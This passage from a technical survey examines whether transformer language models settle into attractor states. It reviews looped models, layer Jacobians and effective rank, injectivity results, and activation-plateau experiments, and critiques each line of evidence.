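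The paper plots the final token's activation over 16 iterations, projected onto two dimensions. The points from iterations 8 to 16 fell in one place, while the activations of Parcae, a looped model, were still drifting. Convergence depended on how often the small model received y₀. When it received y₀ at every step, 99.7% of tokens converged within the limit, compared with 12.4% when it received y₀ only at the start. The supporting theorem assumes that R contracts distances near the fixed point. Training doesn't guarantee this, as the paper notes, but the measured Jacobians generally satisfied it.

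The larger models predicted text well:

| Model | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity on Lambada | Core score | Extended Core score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 770M weights | 13.08 | 22.37 | 22.42 | 14.20 |
| Parcae, 770M | 12.49 | 19.71 | 25.07 | 15.19 |
| Attractor Model, 770M | 12.09 | 15.21 | 26.83 | 15.42 |
| Transformer, 1.3B | 11.95 | 17.26 | 25.45 | 15.90 |

Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its wider context, and the Core scores average several benchmarks. The Attractor Model beat both models of its size on every measure. Compared with the 1.3B transformer, which trained on twice as many tokens, it did better on two measures and worse on two, so the abstract's claim that it "outperforms" the larger model is too simple. A version with 27 million weights solved 91.4% of the very hard sudokus and 93.1% of the hard mazes it was tested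 on, after training on about 1,000 examples of each. A rival recursive model of the same size solved none, though at 7 million weights it did better than the Attractor Model.

After training, one iteration of the loop gave the best results for language models of every size, and the first proposal y₀, with no iterations, was about as good. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalization, meaning that the ordinary transformer has learned to produce the fixed point directly. So finding that a prediction lies at an attractor is not enough to show that the model computed it by moving towards the attractor step by step.

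### Loops that do not settle

Looped models without this training objective often settle too. The best-studied is Huginn, an open model with 3.5 billion weights. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced it, reports that the state converges for many tokens, but for others it circles in an orbit or drifts steadily in one direction. The researchers restarted the loop from different random states and saw the same fixed points, orbits and drifts. This is direct evidence of attraction, which recordings of an ordinary model can't provide.

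The orbits seem to be rare. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) found that only 0.08% of 2,585 token trajectories in Huginn, or about two, made more than one full turn. The orbits in the original paper were selected examples, so the two findings are compatible. Nobody has established what the orbits do. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) points out that they could carry out part of the computation or be a slow wobble left after everything else has converged.

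The tokens that settle do so at different times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token in Huginn as converged once its state changes by less than 2% per loop for the rest of the run. Some later tokens converged before earlier ones, and a token's position was only weakly related to how long it took to converge (correlation 0.14).

Convergence doesn't require every direction to contract. In the small looped models that *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* trained, the successful update contracted on average but stretched a few directions by a factor of four to five. The paper locates the computation in those directions.

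Activations in a looped model can converge to fixed points across loops and still change from layer to layer. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many looped models each layer of the repeated block converges to a different fixed point, so the activation follows the same cycle on every loop. The large turns that Pandey and colleagues measured between neighbouring layers of ordinary models would therefore be compatible with a fixed point if those layers repeated. Ordinary models run each layer only once, so there is no second loop on which to check whether the activation returns to the same place.

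Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, tracked Huginn's answers instead of its hidden states. They gave it 128 questions each from the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and ARC-Challenge and recorded each option's score after each of 32 loops. On MMLU, the typical change in an option's score relative to the others over four loops fell from about 0.39 early on to about 0.03 near the end. These are differences in log-probability, so 0.03 changes the odds by about 3%.

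Some answers still changed:

| Loop from which the answer is compared with loop 32 | MMLU answers that differed | ARC answers that differed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 of 128 | 77 of 128 |
| 16 | 20 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| 24 | 8 of 128 | 11 of 128 |
| 31 | 4 of 128 | 5 of 128 |

Small changes can flip an answer when two options are nearly tied, so the last row doesn't show that the hidden states failed to converge. Luo and Yu did not test the hidden states for convergence, and they report no orbits. They found little benefit from the later changes, with four MMLU answers going from wrong to right after loop 16 and six from right to wrong.

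The same study tested Ouro, a looped model with 1.4 billion weights that runs only four loops. On MMLU its relative scores still typically changed by about 0.37 on the last loop, so it gives its answer well before the scores have settled. Luo and Yu also found that low-precision arithmetic can make the scores appear to stop changing. In a separate set of 32 MMLU questions, 74 of Huginn's 992 updates left the gaps between the options exactly unchanged in 16-bit arithmetic, but none did in 32-bit arithmetic.

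A model can settle at a fixed point and still give a wrong answer. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) examined a small recursive model and found both right and wrong answers among runs that settled, and also among runs that didn't.

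## Whether trained layers pull activations towards stable states

Researchers looped Huginn until its activations settled, but they can't do this with an ordinary model. They can instead move an activation and see whether later layers bring it back, or calculate from the weights what each layer does to a small disturbance. Researchers have done both with Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Chytas and Singh found their "concept attractors".

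### Moving an activation off its path

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) made the most direct attempt to test this. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and recorded the last token's activation twice in each of the 32 layers, once before attention and once before the MLP. They pooled the 64 activations from every passage and found the two directions in which they vary most. Plotted along those two directions, the activations for different passages follow much the same curved path through the layers.

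They then gave the model the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." At a chosen layer they replaced the activation with a point from a grid in the plane, typically 10 by 10, and plotted its motion over the next 12 snapshots. Activations moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered best. Those moved at layer 0 often ended far from the usual path, and those at layer 31 did even worse. The paper's abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, which doesn't fit these results well. The failure at layer 31 means little, because it is the last layer and activations moved there have almost no network left in which to recover.

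The recoveries are hard to interpret too. A grid point specifies two coordinates, and the method sets the other 4,094 to their average over all passages and layers. Moving an activation to a grid point therefore erases nearly everything specific to the prompt, and the paper doesn't report whether the model still predicted the same next token. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such jumps may not show how a model responds to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping activations between inputs instead. The usual path is also common to all the passages, so a return to it can't be a return to a stable state specific to "all" rather than "the".

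A two-dimensional plot can also make a state appear to recover from a disturbance when the disturbance has only turned into a direction the plot leaves out. As a simpler example, suppose we plot only the first coordinate of a two-dimensional state, and a layer rotates every disturbance by 90°. A disturbance of (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), which is just as long but doesn't show on the plot.

The study's other measurements give mixed evidence of settling. The steps between snapshots grew longer through the network, most steeply in the last third, whereas activations coming to rest would take shorter steps. But the activations also grew longer, and their direction changed less and less from one snapshot to the next. Pandey and colleagues found larger changes in direction near the end of three smaller models, though they compared whole layers rather than half-layers.

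Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each entry of the activation against its rate of change and found about 10.7 loops per entry, which they compare to unstable periodic orbits. But any quantity that rises and falls traces loops in such a plot, because the point moves right while the rate of change is positive and left while it is negative, so the loops show only that a typical entry rose and fell about that many times.

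### What each layer does to a small disturbance

A Jacobian avoids the problem of large jumps because it describes how a layer responds to a tiny push in any direction. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. For each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, they passed the last token's activation through a copy of the layer as if it were the only token in the text. They then averaged the 1,000 Jacobians for each layer. Because the token has no others to attend to, these Jacobians leave out the effects of attention between tokens.

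The study describes the average matrices by their eigenvalues. A real eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks a direction that it doesn't turn. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair corresponds to a plane in which the matrix rotates vectors while stretching or shrinking them. In every layer of every model, about 98% of the eigenvalues belonged to such pairs. Rotation is compatible with attraction, since a disturbance can spiral inward. The figure of 98% doesn't show that the models have learned to rotate activations, because a matrix of this size filled with independent, normally distributed random numbers has, on average, only about 50 real eigenvalues out of 4,096, which leaves almost 99% in pairs.

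The sizes of the eigenvalues matter more for attraction. Every layer had some larger than 1, and in Llama's middle layers they made up 17–30% of the total. A matrix with such an eigenvalue stretches at least some disturbances. At least some of the individual Jacobians in each average must do so too, because an average of matrices can't stretch a direction by more than the individual matrices do on average.

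So no layer contracts distances everywhere, but the rule for the ball in two wells doesn't either, and it still has stable states. A layer could bring prompts about Harry Potter closer together while moving them further from prompts about Star Wars. We can't tell whether it does from an average over unrelated Wikipedia passages.

To follow a disturbance through many layers, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians together and calculated the effective rank of the product. They started from its singular values σᵢ, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches a particular set of perpendicular directions:

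effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

A matrix that stretches k directions equally and maps the rest to zero has an effective rank of k. Llama's last layer had an effective rank of about 436. For the whole stack of layers it was 6.7, so disturbances to the input reach the final activation mainly through about seven of 4,096 directions. For Gemma's full stack of 42 layers, the effective rank was 5.9.

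OLMo provides a control because its developers published its random starting weights. The whole stack had an effective rank of about 326 with those weights and about 42 after training. Training therefore produces much of the narrowing, although the drop is about eightfold, not the "two orders of magnitude" the paper mentions. Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the 512 largest singular values for Llama and for OLMo's whole stack, so the figures of 436 and 326 could be too low. In that case, the narrowing is even stronger.

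### Why few surviving directions do not amount to contraction

Effective rank depends only on the relative sizes of a matrix's singular values, so it doesn't show whether the matrix contracts distances. A matrix that halves every distance has full effective rank. Effective rank can also be low when nothing shrinks, and it is only 1.06 for a matrix that stretches one direction tenfold and leaves a second unchanged.

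A small matrix shows how a low rank, shrinking eigenvalues and a growing disturbance can go together:

M = [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]]

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so repeatedly applying M makes every disturbance die out eventually. But the first application turns (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long. The second gives (10, 0.25) and the third (7.5, 0.125). The disturbance stays longer than it was at the start until the eighth application. M's singular values are about 10.02 and 0.025, so its effective rank is barely above 1, but it amplifies the one direction that survives about tenfold.

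Mathematicians call a matrix like M non-normal because it lacks a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. In a transformer, the disturbance may never decay, because the next layer applies a different matrix. Suppose the next layer applies M flipped across its diagonal, [[0.5, 0], [10, 0.5]], whose eigenvalues are also both 0.5. It turns (10, 0.5) into (5, 100.25). Together, the two layers have lengthened the original disturbance about a hundredfold, even though all their eigenvalues are below 1.

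If we replace the 10 in M with 0, the eigenvalues stay at 0.5, but the effective rank rises to 2 and M becomes a contraction. Fernando and Guitchounts did much the same to the real models. They rewrote each average Jacobian so that its eigenvalues lay on the diagonal and the non-normal part lay above it, as in M. They then removed or doubled the non-normal part and recalculated the effective rank of the whole stack:

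| Model | Non-normal part removed | As trained | Non-normal part doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The middle column differs somewhat from the earlier figures, apparently because this calculation truncates the product in a different order. Replacing the non-normal part with random numbers of the same overall size raised Llama's effective rank to 216, so the learned arrangement of the numbers matters. Strengthening the trained non-normal part from zero increased the overall size of the product by several powers of ten.

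In the trained models, the narrowing occurs together with amplification, so it is weak evidence for a low-dimensional attracting path. Such a path would require disturbances in the other directions to shrink relative to the activation itself. A low effective rank shows only that they shrink relative to the few disturbances that grow the most.

### Averages and individual prompts

Averaging Jacobians over prompts can also produce a contraction even when no individual Jacobian contracts. Suppose a layer rotates disturbances by 90° clockwise for one prompt and 90° anticlockwise for another. Both Jacobians preserve length, but their average is the zero matrix.

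*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a practical problem. The Jacobian lens, an Anthropic method for reading words from a model's intermediate activations, averages Jacobians over many texts and token positions. In four open models, the leading singular values of the average Jacobian differed clearly from those of the individual Jacobians. The paper proves that the average favours directions whose effect is large and consistent across contexts and token positions, while effects that depend on the context tend to cancel out. Some of the narrowing in Llama could therefore be due to such cancellation, but probably not all of it, because James Golden found an even stronger narrowing in Llama 3.2 3B in 2025 with a different method, which freezes the model's nonlinear parts at their values for a given input.

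Farid measured individual prompts and included attention between tokens. He used two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. For each layer, he took the activations for 16 tokens together and found the disturbance that the layer stretches most. He took the logarithm of the stretching factor and subtracted the growth of the activations themselves. In Pythia-160M, the average per layer rose during training from 0.59 to 2.17, which means that stretching relative to the activations' growth rose from about 1.8-fold to 8.8-fold. In Pythia-70M, the average rose from 0.75 to 2.32. If training taught each layer to damp every disturbance, these averages should have fallen below zero.

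The stack as a whole changed much less. In Pythia-160M, its largest logarithmic stretching, divided by the number of layers, rose from 0.45 to 0.58. The two results are compatible because consecutive layers usually stretch different directions most. If one layer stretches x eightfold and shrinks y to an eighth, and the next does the reverse, the pair leaves every disturbance unchanged. Fernando and Guitchounts found the same mismatch in larger models. In Llama and Gemma, the 64 directions into which a layer writes most strongly overlapped the 64 to which the next layer is most sensitive about as much as expected by chance, or less.

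Farid's figure for the whole stack still includes the growth of the activations. His other numbers imply that this growth is about 0.47 per layer in the trained Pythia-160M, and subtracting it leaves about 0.1. Even the fastest-growing disturbance therefore grows only slightly faster than the activations. Farid measured only the most stretched direction, so disturbances in many other directions could be shrinking.

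Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, calculated the Jacobian of each part of a layer. Attention and the MLP expanded disturbances, while normalisation and the residual connections counteracted this. This suggests how a model could be fairly robust without attractors. If the activation grows from length 10 to length 100 while a disturbance stays at length 1, normalisation reduces the disturbance's influence on later layers to a tenth, even though nothing has pulled the activation towards a stable state.

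### Whether the motion runs downhill

In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) tested whether activations in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M settle as the ball in two wells does, by moving downhill. An activation's path through the layers depends heavily on context, so Quemy averaged over many contexts. For "dog", Quemy found every position in 25,000 Wikipedia articles where the next token is "dog", such as "the" in "he walked the dog", and averaged the activations at those positions separately for each layer. This gave 25,268 paths for Pythia-160M, one per vocabulary token, each with 13 points from the input to the last layer.

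Quemy reduced each point to 16 coordinates, z, and fitted an equation of motion:

zₗ₊₁ = zₗ + aₗ(zₗ) + noise

The drift aₗ is the expected step of a token at position zₗ. The noise is the difference between the actual step and the drift, and its size and direction can depend on the position. Quemy fitted the equation to 80% of the tokens and tested it on the rest. A drift with quadratic terms explained a median of 83% of the variation in the steps, compared with 69% for a linear drift.

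Stable states might be places where activations crowd together, in which case each layer should move tokens towards denser regions. For particles in equilibrium on a fixed landscape, physics gives an exact relation:

a = D∇log p

Here p is the density of particles, and the matrix D describes the noise. Whatever the noise, D makes the drift point less than 90° away from the direction in which the density rises. Quemy tested this for every held-out token. The drift pointed towards higher density for 48% of them, and for 49% when Quemy paired each token with the density gradient at another token. In simulations that obeyed the relation, the same test gave 100%, so it would have detected the effect. A related test on individual activations, without averaging, also found almost no alignment.

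This is good evidence that the layers don't simply move activations into crowded regions, but it doesn't rule out attractors. If a thousand balls were released packed closely around the hilltop between the two wells, every ball would roll away from the densest part of the crowd in the first few jumps, so the test would give 0% although both wells attract. The density of activations also depends on where they started, and 12 layers may be too few to remove that dependence.

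Quemy then looked for another landscape that the drift descends. The best one built from terms up to the third power accounted for 55–96% of the drift that an unrestricted quadratic formula could explain, depending on the layer. The remaining 4–45% was rotational. Motion around a circle can't be downhill all the way, because it returns to its starting height. The reduction to 16 coordinates creates some of this rotation. When Quemy simulated a full-width flow with no rotation, the reduced version was still 1–23% rotational.

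A fit of up to 96% is encouraging for applying Thom's classification, which assumes motion on a landscape. But a landscape need not contain wells, since activations can move downhill without one. This kind of landscape can't contain two wells, because its height along the straight line between them would be a cubic function of one variable, which has at most one local minimum. Quemy also fitted a new landscape at each layer, so any well at one layer could be gone at the next.

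The averaging also makes separate basins harder to find, so the study could miss some that exist for individual prompts. Several basins require nonlinearity, because a map that only stretches, turns and shifts has at most one isolated fixed point. At full width, about 17% of a typical step was nonlinear for individual activations, but only 3% for the averaged paths.

One result does count against a simple form of settling. When Quemy used the fitted equation to simulate whole paths, the simulated tokens bunched together, and halfway through the network their spread was only 0.53 times that of the real tokens. The equation draws new noise at each layer. When each simulated token instead kept the deviations of one real token throughout, the spread stayed between 0.93 and 1.19 times the real spread until the final step. This suggests that part of what the equation treats as noise is the token's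 identity, which the real layers preserve. Ranking tokens by how closely they point in the average direction also gave a similar order at the input and the output, with a correlation of 0.76.

### Distinct prompts keep distinct activations

If activations settled far enough towards a stable state, two different prompts could end with exactly the same activation. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that this almost never happens. A function is injective if it gives different outputs for different inputs. Here the inputs are prompts up to some maximum length, and the output is the last token's final activation.

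The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as x² + y² − 1 is zero only on a circle, which has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate the two prompts, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same activations. A step of gradient descent can't squeeze a region with volume onto a set without volume, so the result still holds after any finite number of steps.

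The theorem requires smooth components and step sizes between 0 and 1. The original transformer's MLP isn't smooth in this sense because it sets negative entries to zero, but the GELU function in GPT-2 is. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts, drawn from a set of 100,000, and found no collisions in any of their models. For GPT-2 Small, they recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from the activations at all positions of one layer.

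An injective map can bring points closer together, but it can't make them equal. Halving is injective, for example, and repeated halving brings all numbers towards zero without making any two of them equal. The balls in the two wells and the tokens in the clustering theorems behave the same way. The injectivity theorem also only compares prompts with one another, so it doesn't apply to an activation that a researcher has moved to a place no prompt reaches.

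The distances in the experiment are better evidence of whether layers pull activations together. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between the activations of any two prompts was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. It also grew in the other models. If the layers were pulling similar prompts together in absolute terms, we would expect this distance to fall. But activations get longer through the layers, so the same prompts could still be converging in angle. The closest pair at the first layer also may not be the closest at the last.

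### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of these studies tests whether a trained model brings the activations of related prompts together after a disturbance. A researcher could test this with pairs of prompts that differ only in wording and should be followed by the same token, and other pairs that should be followed by different tokens. At layer 10 of Llama's 32, the researcher would push the last token's activation in one prompt part of the way towards its counterpart in the other, then run the remaining layers. Random pushes of the same length would show how the layers respond to disturbances in general.

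The researcher should measure the distance from the undisturbed path at every later layer, in all 4,096 dimensions, and divide it by the typical distance between unrelated prompts at that layer. Using every dimension prevents a rotation from looking like a recovery, and dividing corrects for longer activations. The gaps between the logits should also return to their undisturbed values. Even a weak pull would show up, because if each layer removed a tenth of the relative distance, less than a tenth of the original would remain after 22 layers.

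If there are attractors, pushes towards a paraphrase should fade. Short pushes towards a prompt with a different next token should also fade, but pushes beyond some length should move the activation into the other prompt's group. An effect that stays proportional to the push would instead favour the directions account. Farid usefully proposes also fitting a linear operator to the paths and checking whether it predicts the effect of an intervention several layers later. A linear operator can describe the steady fading of small pushes, but not a switch from one basin to another.

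If the push changes only the last token's activation, attention in later layers can copy information from the intact activations at other positions and restore what was lost. That recovery would come from the rest of the prompt, not from a stable state in the last token's activation. A second run should therefore disturb every position. A third should repeat the test on a copy of the model with its initial random weights. Equally strong recovery there would come from the architecture rather than training.

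Experiments on activation plateaus, neighbourhoods in which a push barely changes the output, already cover part of this design. The comparison between paraphrases and unrelated prompts would be decisive. If the relative distance between paraphrases stayed the same or grew after the push, the layers would not be pulling them together, and the clusters that Chytas and Singh recorded in the same model would need another explanation, such as vectors that related prompts share.

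## Whether small disturbances are absorbed and large ones cause jumps

Thom's picture predicts that if a researcher pushes a single activation by growing amounts, the output will hardly change at first, then jump when the activation crosses a border. Trained models behave roughly this way. But a network that corrects small errors, or one that merely responds steeply, would also do this. Whether the behavior supports Thom's picture therefore depends on the details of the flat stretch and the jump.

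### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, blended the activations of two prompts. One was "The house at the end of the street was very", for which the model's top prediction was "quiet". The other ended in "was in", and the top prediction was "a". They recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for each prompt, A and B. Then they ran the first prompt again, replaced that activation with

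A + t(B − A)

for 50 values of t between 0 and 1, and measured how far the activation after the last layer moved from its usual value. In Qwen2-0.5B it hardly moved at first, jumped partway along, and then hardly moved again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. Other researchers call them activation plateaus.

For similar prompts, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and one ending in "a cloud of dust", the curve was almost a straight line. Janiak and colleagues infer that such prompts share a region. But they divided each curve by its height at t = 1, so the curves don't show how large the total change was. A straight line suggests that no border lies between the prompts, but it doesn't show whether the layers bring their activations closer together, as the attractor account requires.

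Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, the typical curve was steeper in larger Qwen2 and OLMo models, and it grew steeper during training. With random starting weights, it was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues also took a flat slice through three activations and coloured each point by which of the three outputs it produced. Early in training the colours blended smoothly, and later they formed solid patches with sharp borders. The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

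Continuity and architecture alone don't explain the wide plateaus and steep borders, because the untrained models lack them. Any continuous function changes little when its input changes little enough. Nonaka (2026) points out in *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* that every activation therefore has some stable neighbourhood, even in a network with random weights. An untrained transformer also has the same normalisation, attention and MLPs as a trained one. Softmax can't be responsible either, because Janiak and colleagues took their measurements before that step. Training therefore produces the regions, but this doesn't tell us whether it does so by creating attractors.

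The regions are also much larger than the linear pieces of the network. An MLP that sets negative numbers to zero divides its input space into many small cells, called polytopes, and acts as a linear function within each one. A neuron switches on or off at each wall between cells. In the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B, each MLP neuron has a gate that controls how much it passes on. Between two dissimilar prompts, hundreds or thousands of these gates changed sign while the output jumped only once, so a jump isn't simply one neuron switching.

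### Absorbed disturbances or stretched borders

A plateau could form gradually as each layer pulls activations towards one end or the other. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, tested this in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They blended two activations early in the network and calculated each blend's relative distance from the two endpoints at every later layer:

d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

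Here A and B are the undisturbed activations at that layer, and x is the activation the blend produces there. The plateaus grew flatter and the border steeper with each layer. When Shinkle and Heimersheim held the MLPs' outputs constant across all the blends, the plateaus disappeared. Holding the attention outputs constant made little difference, so the plateaus don't depend on attention copying information from intact tokens. A version of the model without its usual normalisation had almost the same plateaus.

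Evenly spaced blends ended up bunched near the two endpoints, much as balls in two wells would. But relative distance can produce this pattern even when no distances shrink. Suppose A and B lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and the layers stretch the segment from 0.45 to 0.55 a hundredfold and leave the rest unchanged. A and B are now 10.9 apart. A blend that started at 0.4 is still 0.4 from A, but because the middle segment has grown, its relative distance has fallen from 40% to under 4%, which makes the plateau look flat.

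Another measurement by Shinkle and Heimersheim points towards stretching. In GPT-2 Large, the MLPs responded weakly to small changes on the plateaus and strongly at the border. Each layer of a residual network adds its update to the old activation, so a disturbance that leaves the update unchanged survives at full size. It shrinks only if the update changes to oppose it. In the ball's rule, the slope of the update is −0.2 at the bottom of a well and +0.1 on the hilltop, so the update is more sensitive in the wells than at the border, the reverse of GPT-2 Large's pattern. This isn't conclusive, because they measured the overall size of each MLP's Jacobian, which could hide a strong opposing response in a few directions.

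The difference may hardly affect the prediction, because a displacement of 0.4 is small when the alternatives are 10.9 apart. But it matters a great deal for the attractor account, since stretching the border separates two groups without drawing the members of either group together.

### Error correction in superposition

Ignoring small disturbances would help a network that stores features in superposition, even if the network has no attractors. As in the earlier example of three directions in a plane, each active feature gives false readings on others, and these errors could build up if every layer computed with them and passed them on. A layer can prevent this by ignoring small readings and responding to large ones. A push in a random direction spreads over many features and gives each a tiny reading that the layer can ignore, so it must be larger to cross a feature's threshold than a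 push along that feature's direction.

In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) proposed this explanation for plateaus in GPT-2 Small. When they rotated early activations in random directions, the predicted probabilities barely changed until about 40°. They measured the change with KL divergence, which grows with the square of a small change in the logits, so its curve starts flat in any smooth model. Their comparison with artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution is better evidence, because those showed no such plateau. Even so, Heimersheim acknowledged that the result might only mean that GPT-2 behaves oddly on unfamiliar activations. A commenter argued that a model which predicts well and represents concepts as directions would give similar results without superposition.

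Later work weakened the original experiment's additional finding that pushes towards another real activation had more effect than random pushes. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, built a better set of random directions, and Heimersheim then acknowledged that the choice of baseline might explain most of the difference. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder. They pushed each one towards a random activation and recorded how soon the change at layer 11 passed a fixed size. The artificial activations lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. If an activation were just a sum of such features, a realistic sum should have a plateau too. Either the autoencoder's features are poor copies of the model's own, or the plateaus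 depend on something that the sum leaves out.

A more exact test depends on the shape of a plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B, where they found plateaus even though Janiak and colleagues had listed Gemma as an exception. They rotated the last token's activation **a** at layer 2 while keeping its length fixed:

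**a**(α) = cos(α) **a** + sin(α) ‖**a**‖ **u**

Here **u** is a unit vector perpendicular to **a**, and α is the angle of rotation. They measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short passages. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which this movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the lower of their two peak movements.

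Next they mixed two directions. With a mixing angle φ, 0° means only the first direction and 90° only the second. If α₁ and α₂ are the breaking angles of the pure directions, the breaking angle α of each mixture closely followed a curve called a superellipse:

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

The exponent p shows whether the model responds differently to mixtures than to pure directions. At p = 2, the curve is an ellipse, and a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction once we adjust for how sensitive the model is to each direction. Above 2, mixtures need a larger push. As p goes to infinity, the curve approaches a rectangle, and in that limit the plateau breaks only when the push along one of the two directions crosses that direction's threshold.

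Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built concept directions from pairs of prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", averaging the difference between their activations. They covered 14 contrasts such as gender and wealth, ten natural languages and nine programming languages, and compared the results with other kinds of direction:

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
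|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Most active sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components (directions of greatest variation) | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

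The randomly paired activations are the strictest control, because they differ from the concept directions only in lacking a shared meaning. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the concept directions towards random ones, the exponent p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The exponents for concept directions also stayed above 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B.

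The effect is consistent but small. An even mixture of two equally sensitive directions breaks the plateau when sin α is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times its value for a pure direction. At p = 2.3 this factor is 1.05, compared with 1 for no effect and 1.41 for fully independent thresholds. The true effect could be larger, because a concept direction only estimates whatever feature the model uses. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions, but 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

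An exponent above 2 fits superposition because p = 2 allows too few distinct directions. At p = 2, the response depends on a sum of squares, which a matrix with one row per dimension fully describes. Such a matrix can't single out more directions than there are dimensions, and superposition requires many more. Separate thresholds for each feature don't have this limit.

These results favour error correction over the plainest attractor account. The directions account allows recovery from small pushes if recovery depends on the direction of the push, as it does in these results. The idea of a basin doesn't imply that its border should lie slightly further away along mixtures of concepts. The way pushes combine also fits the directions account better. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim pushed towards both "poverty" and "female", Gemma continued "The other day I met someone who" by describing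 a homeless woman, rather than settling on one concept. This is weaker evidence, because the two concepts don't compete and there could be a basin for poor women.

The attractor account could still be right, because a basin can have any shape, including one with blunt corners between feature directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say that plateaus could reflect broad basins, or a mechanism that returns activations to a low-dimensional manifold. They also report preliminary work in which directions with a high exponent did not otherwise behave like features, so an exponent p > 2 is not enough to identify a feature.

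### Separated regions in Gemma 3 27B

Two informal experiments extend the idea of borders, and one uses Thom's terms. The discussion forum LessWrong rejected both under its rules against heavy reliance on AI-generated text. The experiments deserve caution, but their measurements are specific enough to assess.

In one experiment, researchers gave Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, 207 prompts and recorded the activations at layer 40. A clustering algorithm divided the activations into five groups, roughly by type of answer. The researchers then linked each prompt to its eight nearest neighbours and compared the shortest path through these links between two prompts with the straight line between them. For prompts in different groups, the path was 2.7 to 3 times as long as the straight line. For two pairs within a group, the ratio was 1.000. They concluded that empty regions separate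 the groups.

But a ratio of exactly 1.000 only means that the two prompts were directly linked. The longer paths can also occur without empty regions. With only 207 points in 5,376 dimensions, many pairs can be about equally far apart, and a path through two other points is then about three times as long as the direct line.

They also blended activations at layer 40 and let the model write. With the prompt "The capital of France is" and an activation from a prompt about a cat on a mat, the text was the same list of capitals up to t = 0.5 and the same passage about French landmarks from 0.6 onwards. But text is a poor test of jumps, because if the program always picks the likeliest token, the text stays identical until another token becomes likelier, however smoothly the probabilities change. The text also switched for one pair within the same group, from European capitals to the Nile. In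 another run, blending a story about a lighthouse keeper with the France prompt produced a keeper named "Paris", which looks more like mixing than settling into one of two basins.

The paper tested for attraction by starting generation from activations at the borders and following the layer-40 activation over 40 new tokens. The activation moved closer to the centre of a group about half the time, as expected by chance, and activations that started at the centres behaved the same way. The paper therefore describes the groups as launch pads rather than attractors. Because the test followed activations across generated tokens, it leaves open whether layers 41 to 62 absorb a disturbance within a single pass.

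### A fold and a cusp in GPT-2

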